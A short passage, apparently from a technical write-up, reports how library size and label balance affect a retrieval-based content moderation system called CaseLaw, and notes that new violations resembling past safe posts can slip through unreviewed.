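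The library also needs to be broad and balanced. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%, because common labels had more cases to vote for them. Sending unfamiliar posts to a person is a useful safeguard that TikTok's router lacks. But CaseLaw's library contains safe cases as well as harmful ones, so a new kind of violation that looks like an old harmless post can still be voted safe without anyone seeing it.
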